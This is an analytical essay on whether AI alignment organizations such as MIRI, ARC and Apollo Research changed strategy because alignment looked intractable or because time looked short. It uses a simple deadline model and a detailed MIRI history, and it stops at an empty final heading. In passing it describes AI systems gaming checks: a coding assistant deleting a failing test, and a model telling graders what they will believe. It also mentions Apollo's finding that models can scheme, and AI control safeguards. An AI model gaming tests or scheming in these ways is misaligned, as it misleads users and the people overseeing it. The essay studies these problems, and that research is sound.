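# Do alignment organizations change course because the problem is intractable or because time is short?

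## Which organizations changed course, and what explanations are on offer?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, a coding assistant is misaligned if it deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, because the user wanted working code. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expects modern machine-learning methods to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up to large enough computers and datasets. ARC acknowledges that developers may adapt before such failures become catastrophic, but it wants better methods in use well before then.

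The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organization in the field, began working on alignment around 2003. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Both organizations hoped to find methods that would still work on AI far more capable than people. From 2023 on, MIRI moved its main effort to policy, ARC's evaluation team left to become a separate organization, and several other groups dropped ambitious technical programs for different or more modest ones.

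Observers disagree about why these organizations changed course. Some conclude that alignment proved intractable, meaning that the effort in question could not solve it. Others think the research ran out of time because AI improved faster than anyone had planned for. The dispute is harder to follow because "intractable" can mean that a problem is unsolvable by any possible effort, by present-day humans, by one research program, or only in the years that remain.

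### The kinds of work involved

A worst-case program is research that seeks methods that would work even if the AI were actively trying to defeat them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works in this spirit. Its researchers take a proposed algorithm and look for any plausible story in which it eventually breaks down, and they remain unsatisfied as long as one exists. For example, if people tried to make an AI truthful by grading its answers, the AI could learn to give whatever answers the graders would believe, and it would get full marks as long as nobody could check. Raising that objection takes no experiment, so ARC can consider many ideas quickly. ARC acknowledges that the approach may miss methods that exploit some helpful structure in realistic models. Outsiders also have trouble judging the work, because it is hard to distinguish years of well-reasoned rejections from a lack of progress.

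A theory-first organization expects mathematical and conceptual work to produce progress before experiments on current models do. MIRI was one for years. From 2013 its main subject was agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealized agent. Shallow Review's *Theory*, a catalogue of research agendas, lists the closely related problem of how an aligned system that modifies itself might become unaligned, and what would prevent that. Researchers can work on this problem without experimenting on existing AI models.

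ARC is also theory-first, but it studies real neural networks. It looks for mechanistic explanations, which derive a network's behavior from its internal computation, not from sampling its outputs. Christiano's example in *Returning to ARC* (2026) is a current language model that solves randomly generated mathematics problems at a high rate. Anyone can measure that rate by running the model, but nobody can yet calculate it by analyzing how the model works. Most work in interpretability, the broader field that studies the insides of networks, is more experimental than ARC's.

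Evaluations test what an AI model can do or tends to do, and developers and governments use them to judge the model's risk. Apollo Research, a London group, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release in 2024. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that, in the group's tests, several leading models were capable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that their developers or users did not intend. Such an evaluation can reveal a danger without reducing it, which is why some people see a move from alignment research to evaluations as a retreat.

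Technical governance is research on how rules for AI could be designed, monitored and enforced. The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also includes identifying where intervention is needed and judging whether a proposed action would help. For example, MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* sent the US government comments on a proposed rule about reporting the development of advanced AI models and computing clusters. The team's larger goal is what MIRI calls an "Off Switch," the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development internationally, leading eventually to a coordinated halt.

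Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work, a level usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). They affect which research is worth doing. A program that needs twenty years to produce a usable method is close to worthless to someone with short timelines, who expects AGI in five years, but a reasonable bet for someone with long timelines, who expects it in forty, even if they agree completely about its scientific merits.

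### What changed, and when

A pivot here means a lasting change in what an organization devotes most of its staff and money to. Seven cases come up repeatedly in the debate, but not all of them qualify.

| Organization | Work before | Work after | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Alignment research: agent foundations, then a more engineering-heavy program | Public communication and policy first, with some research continuing | 2023, announced in 2024 |
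| ARC | Alignment theory, plus a team that evaluated AI models | Alignment theory; the evaluation team became METR | 2023 |
| Redwood Research | Adversarial training and interpretability | AI control: safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its developers | 2023 |
| Conjecture | Interpretability | "Cognitive emulation": AI designed to reason in steps that people can follow | 2023 |
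| Google DeepMind's interpretability team | Complete reverse-engineering of neural networks | Specific safety problems, with test tasks to measure progress | 2025 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | Mathematical assurance tools, plus specialised AI systems to use them | A broader set of tools, without the specialised systems | 2025 |
| Apollo Research | Evaluations for scheming, and interpretability | Research on how scheming arises, and monitoring products; evaluations second | 2025–2026 |

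MIRI's change is the largest. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names broad public communication and policy change as the institute's new top priority, though MIRI continued to support several technical research programs. MIRI was still pursuing this direction in the summer of 2026, when it ran a fellowship to expand its technical governance team, according to its *Recommendations for people getting into technical AI*.

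ARC barely counts as having changed course. Its evaluation team grew up inside the organization, and in December 2023 the team announced that this incubation period was ending and that it would become a standalone nonprofit under its new name, METR. ARC kept the theoretical research, so it is a poor example of an organization that abandoned theory for evaluations. Christiano later spent time advising governments and AI developers, then returned in 2026 as executive director, with the theoretical agenda as his main focus.

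In two of the other cases, only part of an organization changed course. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes one research team that used to aim to reverse-engineer networks as fully as possible. The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety and tries the simplest method first. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that funds research, so its pivot was a decision about whom to fund. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), shortly before applications closed, programme director David Dalrymple stopped the selection of a team to build specialised AI and turned to widening the mathematical toolkit that such systems would have used. ARIA had intended the toolkit for controlling physical systems, and the new plan extends it to checking software and hardware, among other things.

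Apollo's change was gradual, so it is hard to date. In December 2024 its staff worked on evaluations and interpretability, with a small governance team. By the time of Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations had become the second priority, behind what Apollo calls the science of scheming, the study of whether and how scheming will emerge in future systems. A new team was also building products to monitor coding agents. Apollo's interpretability lead, Lee Sharkey, had left for the company Goodfire by June 2025, according to Filan (2025) in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. He had earlier worked on interpretability at Conjecture, which is also in the table, according to *Lee Sharkey*, a profile from the research training program MATS. Because the field is small, one senior researcher's departure can look to outsiders like a change in an organization's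 views.

The table's third column shows that MIRI put policy first, while most of the other organizations switched from one kind of technical work to another. Apollo expanded both its governance work and its research. These cases give little support to the common story that alignment organizations gave up on research and went into policy, so an explanation designed around MIRI may fit the others badly.

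### Four explanations

- The technical program failed. Its researchers pursued their best ideas, found that these did not work or led nowhere, and would have stopped even if AGI had been fifty years away.
- Time grew short. AI advanced faster than the organization had expected, so that a program which might have succeeded over several decades no longer had several decades.
- A policy opening appeared. Governments and the public became more willing to act on the risks of AI, and work aimed at them began to promise more than before, whatever had happened in the laboratory.
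- Money and hiring pushed. Funders, customers and recruits favored some kinds of work over others, and the organization went where it could pay its staff and fill its posts.

All four explanations can be true of the same organization. MIRI combines three of them in its own summary, writing that it had grown more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. The phrase "in time" covers both a poor record of progress and a near deadline, without indicating how much each contributed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team likewise cites both its disappointment with ambitious interpretability and the arrival of far more capable models, which opened questions that researchers could not previously test.

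Greater interest from the US government gave Apollo a policy opening, and it planned an office in Washington in response. Its conversion from a nonprofit project to a company was partly commercial. Apollo Research (2026) cited fast-growing market demand for its safety research and evaluations, and raised money from investors to build products. MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of reserves at the end of 2024, more than it had typically held when it ran fundraisers. That figure dates from after the change of strategy, so it cannot rule out financial pressure in 2023, but it does not suggest that MIRI took up policy to stay solvent.

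One way to judge how much each explanation matters in a given case is to ask what the organization would have done if one factor had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. If MIRI's researchers had still expected AGI to be forty years away, would they have kept research as their top priority? If so, short timelines were a major reason for the change, however disappointing the research had been. If they would have changed course anyway, short timelines mostly added to reasons that were already sufficient. Nobody can rerun history to check, and an organization's account of its own motives is imperfect evidence, because it is more comfortable to report that the world changed than that its own ideas did not work.

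Outsiders' accounts have their own biases. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter wrote that much of the "old guard" seemed to have given up on the ideal of fundamental scientific progress that MIRI and Christiano had once pursued. Another objected that many researchers simply believe incremental work can reduce the risk substantially. They disagreed about whether researchers who choose a smaller problem have lost hope of solving the large one or never thought they needed to solve it. Christiano's return to ARC the following year doesn't fit the first explanation well, at least in his case.

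### Who needs the answer

A student choosing a field in 2026 could hear opposite advice from people with long experience of the problem. MIRI was training newcomers in technical governance. Christiano was urging people who care about AI safety to consider working at ARC. He gave ARC's most ambitious goals roughly a 10% chance of success before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. If the older theoretical programs failed on their merits, the student should find out exactly which ideas failed and avoid repeating them. If they only ran short of time, the student should ask how soon any new program could produce results. If organizations changed course largely because of money, their choices are weak evidence of which research is promising, and the student would do better to read the research itself.

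The financial explanation is uncomfortable for funders because it makes them part of the cause. Apollo complained in 2024 that fundraising had taken a meaningful amount of its leaders' time away from technical work and management. A grant could revive a sound program that ended for lack of steady funding, but if the program had run out of ideas, the grant would mostly fund more of the work that had already disappointed its own researchers.

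A legislator deciding whether to slow AI development could clearly accomplish something by doing so if alignment research is progressing and only needs more time. If the problem is beyond present-day humans, a short delay would only postpone the trouble. Removing it would take a delay long enough for something else to change, such as human abilities or scientific tools. Christiano expects that even a successful effort to buy time would probably yield months or years, not decades. A legislator who accepts that estimate needs to know whether any current research could finish in that time.

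## Can lack of progress be told apart from lack of time?

A hard problem and a near deadline both make a research program less likely to finish before AGI arrives. An outsider who sees only an organization's decision to stop cannot tell which one was the reason. Insiders may be unsure too. When MIRI's leaders moved their main efforts away from a large research project, executive director Nate Soares wrote in MIRI (2020) that the cause could be poor execution, the difficulty of the domain or a flawed theory. He added that the work had also moved too slowly for the deadline.

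### Four meanings of "intractable"

In the most extreme sense, an intractable problem is impossible in principle, like building a perpetual motion machine. The usual argument that alignment is intractable in this sense starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what computer programs do rather than how their code looks. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves that way. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AGI and concludes that no verifier can certify safe behavior on every possible input. The paper adds, from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that an AI could be safe even though nobody could prove it within a given formal framework.

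Rice's theorem implies that no program can correctly judge whether every possible AI is aligned. Given any such checker, a programmer could write an AI that runs a copy of it on the AI's own code and misbehaves whenever the verdict is "aligned." The checker would then be wrong about that AI. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives this argument but concludes that developers can avoid the problem, because they don't have to judge arbitrary programs and can build a system from parts they have already proved safe. For example, they could add a filter that tests each of a model's outputs and replaces any that fail with a harmless default. As long as the model always finishes its computation, the whole system is then safe by the filter's standard. Writing a test that captures what people want is still hard, but Rice's theorem does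 not rule it out.

Even very pessimistic organizations do not generally think alignment is impossible in principle. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not step in, but MIRI still expects that AI could in principle be built without the present dangers.

A problem can also be solvable but beyond present human ability. Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky hold this view of alignment, according to a footnote in MIRI (2024). They think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, but should first enhance human cognition, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produces. If they are right, another fifty years would achieve little if spent on the same kind of research, but might achieve a lot if spent on enhancement.

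One reader of that post disagreed, and thought that researchers might solve the technical problem within ten years. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever come up with original approaches to it, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and an observer at the time could easily have concluded that the subject was too hard for them. A long failure by a small group of like-minded people doesn't show that humans in general would fail.

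A more ordinary possibility is that one approach cannot solve the problem. Other approaches may still work, so this kind of failure is the weakest evidence about the field as a whole. It also doesn't necessarily mean that the attempt was a mistake. A MIRI employee, commenting on a fundraising post (MIRI, 2025), wrote that the institute's research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing.

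Finally, the approach may be sound and the researchers may be making progress, but too slowly to finish before AGI arrives. MIRI thinks alignment could easily take multiple generations of researchers, and considers it extremely unlikely that the world has that long.

Only this last meaning depends on timelines. If AGI turned out to be fifty years further away than people had thought, a program that had been too slow might become fast enough. The extra time would not make an impossible problem solvable or a mistaken approach correct. It also would not make people more intelligent, unless they used it to find a way to do that.

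### A simple model of the deadline

Suppose that a research program has the same chance of success in every year that it continues. Its chance of solving the problem within t years is then

1 − exp(−t/τ)

where τ, the Greek letter tau, measures difficulty. It is the average number of years the solution would take if the work could go on forever. The numbers below are only illustrative, because nobody has measured τ for alignment.

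An organization that expects AGI in 20 years and believes that τ is 40 has a 39% chance of finishing in time. If a surprisingly capable AI model convinces the staff that AGI is only 9 years away, their chance falls to 20%. It also falls to 20% if the deadline stays at 20 years but poor results convince the staff that the problem is harder than they thought and that τ is 90. The formula depends only on the ratio of t to τ, and 9/40 is almost the same as 20/90. Someone who learns only that the organization's estimated chance fell by about half therefore cannot tell whether t or τ changed.

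Doubt that a solution exists can have the same effect. In a discussion of the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the author recommends multiplying the value of the work by the probability that the problem is solvable. If the staff in the example come to put this probability at one half, their original 39% also drops to 20%.

The cases come apart when each organization gets 50 years.

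| What the organization believes | Years to AGI | τ | Chance of success | Chance given 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its original view | 20 | 40 | 39% | 71% |
| AGI is nearer | 9 | 40 | 20% | 71% |
| The problem is harder | 20 | 90 | 20% | 43% |
| There may be no solution | 20 | 40 if solvable | 20% | 36% |

Given more time, the organization that was short of time has the same prospects as it would have had under its original view. The one that found the problem harder recovers only some of its prospects, and the one that doubts whether a solution exists never gets above a 50% chance of success. Asking what an organization would do with more time therefore helps to distinguish a lack of time from a lack of progress, which can't be done from the pivot alone.

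The 9-year figure is realistic for at least one organization. MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023 about when they expected AGI, and the median answer was 9 years. The mean was 14.6 years, and one researcher answered 52. With τ at 40, that researcher should give the work a 73% chance of succeeding, and a colleague at the median should give it 20%. The two could therefore disagree about whether to continue even if they agreed about how hard alignment is.

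Estimates of difficulty also vary widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Garriga-Alonso, who considers alignment much easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. MIRI expects many of the important problems to appear only once AI is dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on the first attempt. The two sides would put very different values of τ into the formula.

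### The next best use of the same people

An organization has reason to drop research when the expected value of that research (the chance of success multiplied by the value of success) falls below that of the next best use of the same people. A 20% chance of solving alignment would be well worth pursuing if the researchers had no better option.

Suppose solving alignment is worth 100 points, and the best policy project available to the staff has an expected value of 30. At a 39% chance of success, the research has an expected value of 39 points, so the organization continues it. If the chance falls to 20%, for whatever reason, policy becomes the better choice. But the organization might also switch without any bad news about research. Suppose politicians become interested in AI risk, and the expected value of the policy project rises from 30 points to 45. The research is still worth 39,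 and t and τ haven't changed. An observer who concluded from the switch that the research had failed, or that AGI was closer, would be wrong.

*Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2024) models two players who can each work on a risky project or take a safe payoff, which is higher for one player than for the other. When the difference is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which the player with the better safe option experiments less. Das, Klein and Schmid suggest that this helps explain why technological innovations often come from startups. Likewise, two alignment organizations could have the same opinion of a theoretical program, but only the one with good access to politicians might leave it.

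MIRI described its policy work as very unlikely to succeed, but chose it because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI was comparing options, so its choice alone does not show how good or bad it thought any one of them was.

Asking an organization how much time it would need to return to research is more informative than asking whether more time would help. In the example, if AGI were 50 years away, research would be worth 71 points to the organization that was short of time and 43 to the one that found the problem harder. Both values are above 30, so both organizations would return to research, and their answers wouldn't distinguish them. But the first would return if it had a little over 14 years until AGI, while the second would need about 32. The organization that left because of the policy opening would need about 24, since its research now has to beat 45 points.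 These figures assume that the policy project keeps its value. If its purpose is to delay AGI, it might be worth less to people who already have decades.

In June 2024, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave and that the members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes," which sounds like a lack of time. In the discussion of the announcement, a reader asked why an organization that wanted a pause in AI development would stop supporting research that a pause was supposed to make time for. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular.

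The answer suggests that MIRI's leaders had doubts about the approach, not only about the time available. It does not prove this, because they may have thought a pause was unlikely. If the chance of a pause is one in ten, research that is useful only during a pause has a tenth of the expected value it would have if a pause were certain. MIRI's leaders could then have declined to fund work they would have supported if they had expected more time.

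### Where the model is too simple

The model assumes that the rate of discovery is constant, and there is some evidence for this from mathematics. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how long a collection of conjectures from Wikipedia stayed open. The data closely fit an exponential curve, which a constant rate would produce, with a half-life of 117 years. If alignment were like these conjectures, τ would be about 169 years, and 20 years of work would have only an 11% chance of success. But Bergal points out that the sample is biased. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually proved it, and especially hard conjectures may become more famous.

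A constant rate also means that researchers learn nothing from failure. After 20 years without a solution, the next 20 look as promising as the first 20 did. The Global Priorities Project considers a model that avoids this by treating the difficulty as unknown, so the longer people work without success, the harder they should think the problem is. In one version, the chance that the next unit of work succeeds is inversely proportional to the amount of work already done. After 20 years of failure, a program is then half as likely to succeed in the coming year as it was after 10.

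In such a model, time and difficulty are even harder to separate. Every year without a solution leaves less time and is also evidence that the problem is hard. MIRI had less time left in 2023 than in 2013, and it had ten more years of disappointing results. Both changes would have happened even if nobody had revised the expected date of AGI.

The formula also combines the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the approach into a single number for difficulty. Wu (2026) separates them in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*. In this model, each approach is either valid or flawed. A flawed approach never succeeds, while a valid one eventually does, and sooner if the problem is easy. The solver cannot see which approaches are valid or whether the problem is easy, only that the solution has not arrived yet.

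For example, suppose that each approach has an even chance of being valid, that the problem has an even chance of being hard, and that valid approaches succeed twice as fast on an easy problem. The solver works on one approach for as long as a valid approach would take, on average, to solve a hard problem, but doesn't succeed. By Wu's formulas, the probability that the approach is valid falls from 50% to 20%, while the probability that the problem is hard rises only from 50% to 55%. The failure is therefore mainly evidence against the approach. If the solver then tries another approach for equally long and also fails, the probability that the problem is hard rises to 59%. This slightly raises the probability that the original approach was valid, to 21%, because it may have just needed more time.

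Wu finds that when a solver doesn't know how hard a problem is, the best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. If the solver knew the difficulty, going back would never make sense. An organization that returns to a program it once dropped may therefore have been right both to drop it and to return. In Wu's model, the solver should never stop looking for new approaches if a hard problem just takes longer to solve, but should eventually stop if "hard" means that no approach can work.

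Another simplification is that t and τ can change independently, when in practice a deadline affects which approach people choose. Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, study a solver with limited time who can either carry out a risky initial idea or look for alternatives. Once found, an alternative still takes time to turn into a solution, so alternatives become less useful as the deadline approaches. The solver may set the initial idea aside to look for alternatives and later return to it. An alignment organization whose timelines shorten might similarly replace a slow, careful research program with a quick, risky one. It would still be doing technical research, and it might never have lost faith in the program it gave up.

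In the model, alignment is also a single problem that people either solve or fail to solve. Many researchers hope for partial results that would make AI somewhat safer, and those could justify a program with little chance of complete success. But partial results are a poor guide to how close the complete solution is. The Global Priorities Project points out that one sub-question may contain almost all of the difficulty, so answering the others may bring the solution only a little closer.

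The formula also leaves out help from AI. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models had solved over half the problems in the First Proof mathematics test by April 2026. If AI speeds up alignment research in a similar way, the last few years before AGI could produce more progress than many earlier years, and 20% would be too low for an organization with nine years left.

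## Why did MIRI move from research to policy?

MIRI changed course twice. In December 2020 its leaders gave up on the research that had excited them most, and they spent the next two years looking for a replacement. They made policy the priority only in 2023. Their reasons for dropping the research may therefore differ from their reasons for choosing policy.

### Agent foundations and the 2017 directions

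Textbook theories of rational choice treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on, like a player looking down at a chessboard. A real AI would be part of the world, far smaller than the rest of it, and would have to reason about itself. MIRI's agent foundations researchers wanted a theory of such "embedded" agents. One of their best-known results, logical induction, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

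In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described the aim of this research as "deconfusion," which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. A student today can reason about infinity better than the best mathematicians of 1700 could, because Georg Cantor and others later worked out the right concepts. Soares hoped to give the developers of AGI equally clear concepts of goals and optimization, though MIRI did not expect these results to tell engineers how to build a safe AI.

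In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI rated its own progress from 1 to 5. It gave the area that includes logical induction a 5 in both 2015 and 2016. Error tolerance, the study of how an AI could stay safe despite mistakes in its design, got a 1 in both years, although MIRI had predicted a 3 each time. The researchers were learning much more about how an ideal agent should reason than about how to make one safe.

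In the same update, senior staff reported that AGI now seemed likely to arrive sooner than they had thought. One reason was AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players without any major new idea, which suggested that AI might need fewer breakthroughs elsewhere too. They still saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. They responded by shifting their research toward work that could produce results sooner and that suited systems resembling the machine learning of the day. Soares also handed some of his public communication to a colleague, partly to spend more time on research. Shorter timelines therefore did not lead MIRI to turn to the public or to governments in 2017.

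The new research directions began that year. Developers train almost all modern AI by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical settings to reduce its errors. This can produce a capable system that nobody understands. MIRI compared the danger to evolution, which favored humans who spread their genes but produced people who enjoy video games and use birth control. It wanted an alternative as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It also built software to test some of the deeper alignment problems.

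The new directions overlapped with agent foundations, because both were attempts to clear up the same confusions. While working mainly on the new directions, Soares solved the original version of an agent foundations problem about how an agent can trust the successors it builds. The practical difference was in hiring. Agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas MIRI believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work. This was a serious advantage because MIRI thought "haste is essential."

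MIRI kept the technical details private, partly because they might help someone build AGI sooner. Nate Soares was still optimistic in public. He thought it very possible that the work would resolve enough confusion in time, and wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

### The failure of December 2020

In December 2019, MIRI still felt that it was making steady progress, though it was disappointed by the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's strategy update that the project had "largely failed," meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

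The three causes Soares considered possible have different implications. If MIRI had executed the project badly, a better team might succeed with the same ideas. If the underlying theory was flawed, no team could succeed with it, but a different theory might work. If the domain was inherently difficult, other organizations should expect to struggle too. Soares did not choose among them. He and many colleagues still had some hope in the theory, and several stayed to try to rescue the project. Outsiders can't tell which cause was responsible either, because they have not seen the technical work.

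The pandemic may have hastened MIRI's decision to drop the project without causing the poor execution. MIRI left its Berkeley office in March 2020, and many of the researchers who moved to the countryside together found that their work went faster there. MIRI listed the decision to drop the project among the results of this faster pace.

Soares also wrote that the work was moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how difficult alignment seemed. This is the ratio of time to difficulty from the simple model above, and either part could have changed. MIRI had announced a new view of timelines in 2017 but did not announce one in 2020. OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 that summer may have worried MIRI's leaders privately, but the update does not mention it. The update does describe three years of work with disappointing results. This suggests that the main change in 2020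 was in how hard the problem looked, and that short timelines made slow progress unacceptable.

MIRI listed several possible plans, all of them for technical research. It might host a variety of research approaches, commit to a completely new one, or carry ideas from the failed project into later work.

The failure did not extend to agent foundations. Some readers thought MIRI was abandoning that research too, and a staff member corrected them. MIRI considered two theoretical projects its most interesting public work of 2020. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. The other was Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered.

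### Two years without a plan

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI looked for more promising plans, supported its older programs on a small scale, debated with other researchers and wrote up its views. When a reader asked about its plan for solving alignment, an employee answered that it didn't currently have one. The employee said MIRI would help fund any idea with even a tiny scrap of hope, but would put everything only into an idea with significant hope. MIRI knew of no idea that met the higher standard.

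According to the same employee, Soares and Yudkowsky were pessimistic because they thought MIRI's research was producing results too slowly for their timelines, not because they thought it had produced nothing. The employee had not checked this description with them, but it is stronger evidence for the lack-of-time explanation than anything in the 2020 update. It also allows for a partial success that the phrase "largely failed" does not suggest.

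MIRI started one notable new project, the Visible Thoughts Project. In November 2021 it offered more than $1 million in bounties for a dataset that might train models to show more of their inner workings. Harlan (2024) reported in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI was closing the project. MIRI had considered it a longshot from the beginning and had also hoped the money would attract someone able to build an organization around it.

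Around the time it announced the bounty, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone." MIRI still did not decide to appeal to governments, because its leaders thought an international agreement would obviously be difficult to reach and enforce. They had much more hope in a technical way to stop the spread of AGI. A careful project would build an AGI for a few limited tasks, align it, and use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. This plan depended on alignment, so the natural response to bad news about alignment research was to do more of it.

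By December 2020 MIRI had lost hope in its main program and believed that AGI might be near, but it did not turn to policy until more than two years later. That delay is the best evidence about what caused the turn. If those two beliefs had been enough to make an organization choose policy, MIRI should have chosen it in 2021.

MIRI was probably not already turning slowly toward governments in these years, because an organization doing so would be unlikely to spend over $1 million on a dataset for training language models. Still, organizations can be slow to act on what they believe, and MIRI later described these years as a time of reorienting.

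### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The following February, Yudkowsky gave a candid interview on the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he wrote an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. The article was the magazine's most viewed page for a week, and according to MIRI it prompted a concerned question at a White House press briefing. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In December, Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, was one of sixteen guests at a Senate forum on the subject. Senator Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

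Bourgon explained MIRI's new strategy in a January 2024 update. The institute now wanted governments to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, and it planned to inform the wider public to make that more likely. Research became its third priority. MIRI would continue some alignment work, but it had become more pessimistic that this work would have time to succeed unless governments intervened.

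Besides MIRI's declining hope in technical solutions, Bourgon cited the moderate success of its communication. He wrote that, at the beginning of 2023, the staff would not have predicted the interest senators showed.

MIRI's experience in 2023 does not prove that the public had become more receptive. MIRI had previously aimed its outreach at technical audiences, so it had little evidence of how anyone else would react. Perhaps ordinary people would have reacted just as reasonably in 2019 if Yudkowsky had written for *TIME* then. If so, the policy opening was partly something MIRI discovered by trying. Statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in machine learning, are better evidence of a real shift, because MIRI did not produce them.

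GPT-4 and its predecessor also affected the decision. Some of MIRI's staff found these models more impressive than they had expected, and concluded that developers might reach AGI with few or no new algorithms. But Bourgon wrote that MIRI already had short timelines, and he described GPT-4 only as a further pessimistic update for some of the staff. This effect is hard to isolate because the same products also alarmed the public, which may have influenced MIRI's choice too.

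In the staff poll from the autumn of 2023, the median estimate was 9 years until AGI, or around 2032, and most of the researchers expected it in under ten years. In 2017 the staff had considered it fairly likely that AGI would not exist by 2035, so their timelines had clearly shortened in between. The poll doesn't show when this happened, and MIRI has not published similar polls from 2020 or 2022, which would be needed to tell how much of the change came with GPT-4.

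Soares, at least, was worried about the future long before MIRI turned to policy. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares stopped saving for retirement because he expects AI to kill everyone. He must have made that decision around 2016, about seven years before MIRI's shift.

### The dissent

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote to the update. She accepted that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but she thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage over the longer term and wanted the institute to hire more people for experimental work. She also doubted that regulation would achieve much in the next one to three years, and expected more from persuading decision makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus about the risks.

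However, Thiergart wanted research that would support regulation, such as ways to measure whether an AI system meets a safety standard. She did not ask MIRI to resume its old program, but she hoped to use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory for regulation. She therefore disagreed with Bourgon about how best to use the staff next, but not necessarily about whether the older work could succeed. A few months later MIRI launched its technical governance team, initially Thiergart and Peter Barnett, which did roughly the work she had described.

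An outside critic in the discussion of the update had disagreed with MIRI for more than a decade. In 2011, the critic thought MIRI was too confident that it could quickly solve alignment itself. The critic now thought MIRI was too confident in the opposite direction, because nobody could be so certain this far ahead of time about how difficult alignment is. MIRI's pessimism may be an unreliable measure of that difficulty, since a group that once underestimated a problem may overestimate it after a painful failure.

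### Should present-day humans attempt alignment at all?

A footnote to the 2024 update also gives Soares and Yudkowsky's view that humans should enhance their own intelligence before attempting alignment. The footnote qualifies the statement that alignment research may not have time to succeed without help from governments. Bourgon noted that people at MIRI had different levels of hope about such research, and attributed the view about enhancement only to Soares and Yudkowsky. Their view is about how hard alignment is, so it implies that even a long halt to AI development would not make the old program worth resuming unless the time was used to raise human intelligence.

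Soares had been far more hopeful in 2018, when he was recruiting excellent engineers in the belief that their work would speed up MIRI's research. The most obvious event between these two positions is the failure of the project he was recruiting them for. He could have changed his mind for other reasons, such as disappointment with the rest of the field, but new timelines alone could not have changed it, because having less time to solve a problem does not show that it is beyond the people working on it.

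Part of the case for human enhancement is political. Officials who had halted AI development would eventually have to decide whether it was safe to continue, which they might find very hard to judge. Soares proposed that researchers could meanwhile stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work on enhancing human cognition or copying human minds into computers. The risks would be lower, and success would be easier to recognize.

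Several readers of the update thought enhancement would be too slow. One estimated that selecting embryos for intelligence would take decades to generations, and saw no feasible way to edit genes for intelligence or upload minds within the next few decades. Another replied that geneticists already knew enough variants to raise an embryo's eventual IQ by about 30 points. Even if that is correct, a child conceived in 2024 would still be in primary school in 2032, when the median MIRI researcher expected AGI. The plan could therefore work only if AGI were much further away or its development were halted for a long time.

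Another reader objected to uploading, saying that whoever owned the server would have absolute power over the person running on it. MIRI never took up enhancement as a program. When readers asked why not, a staff member thought it more likely to make sense for MIRI to encourage others to do that work. The view matters mostly because it implies a long halt. Ten extra years might be enough for somebody who only needed more time for theory, but would do little for somebody waiting for a smarter generation.

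### What happened to the agent foundations researchers

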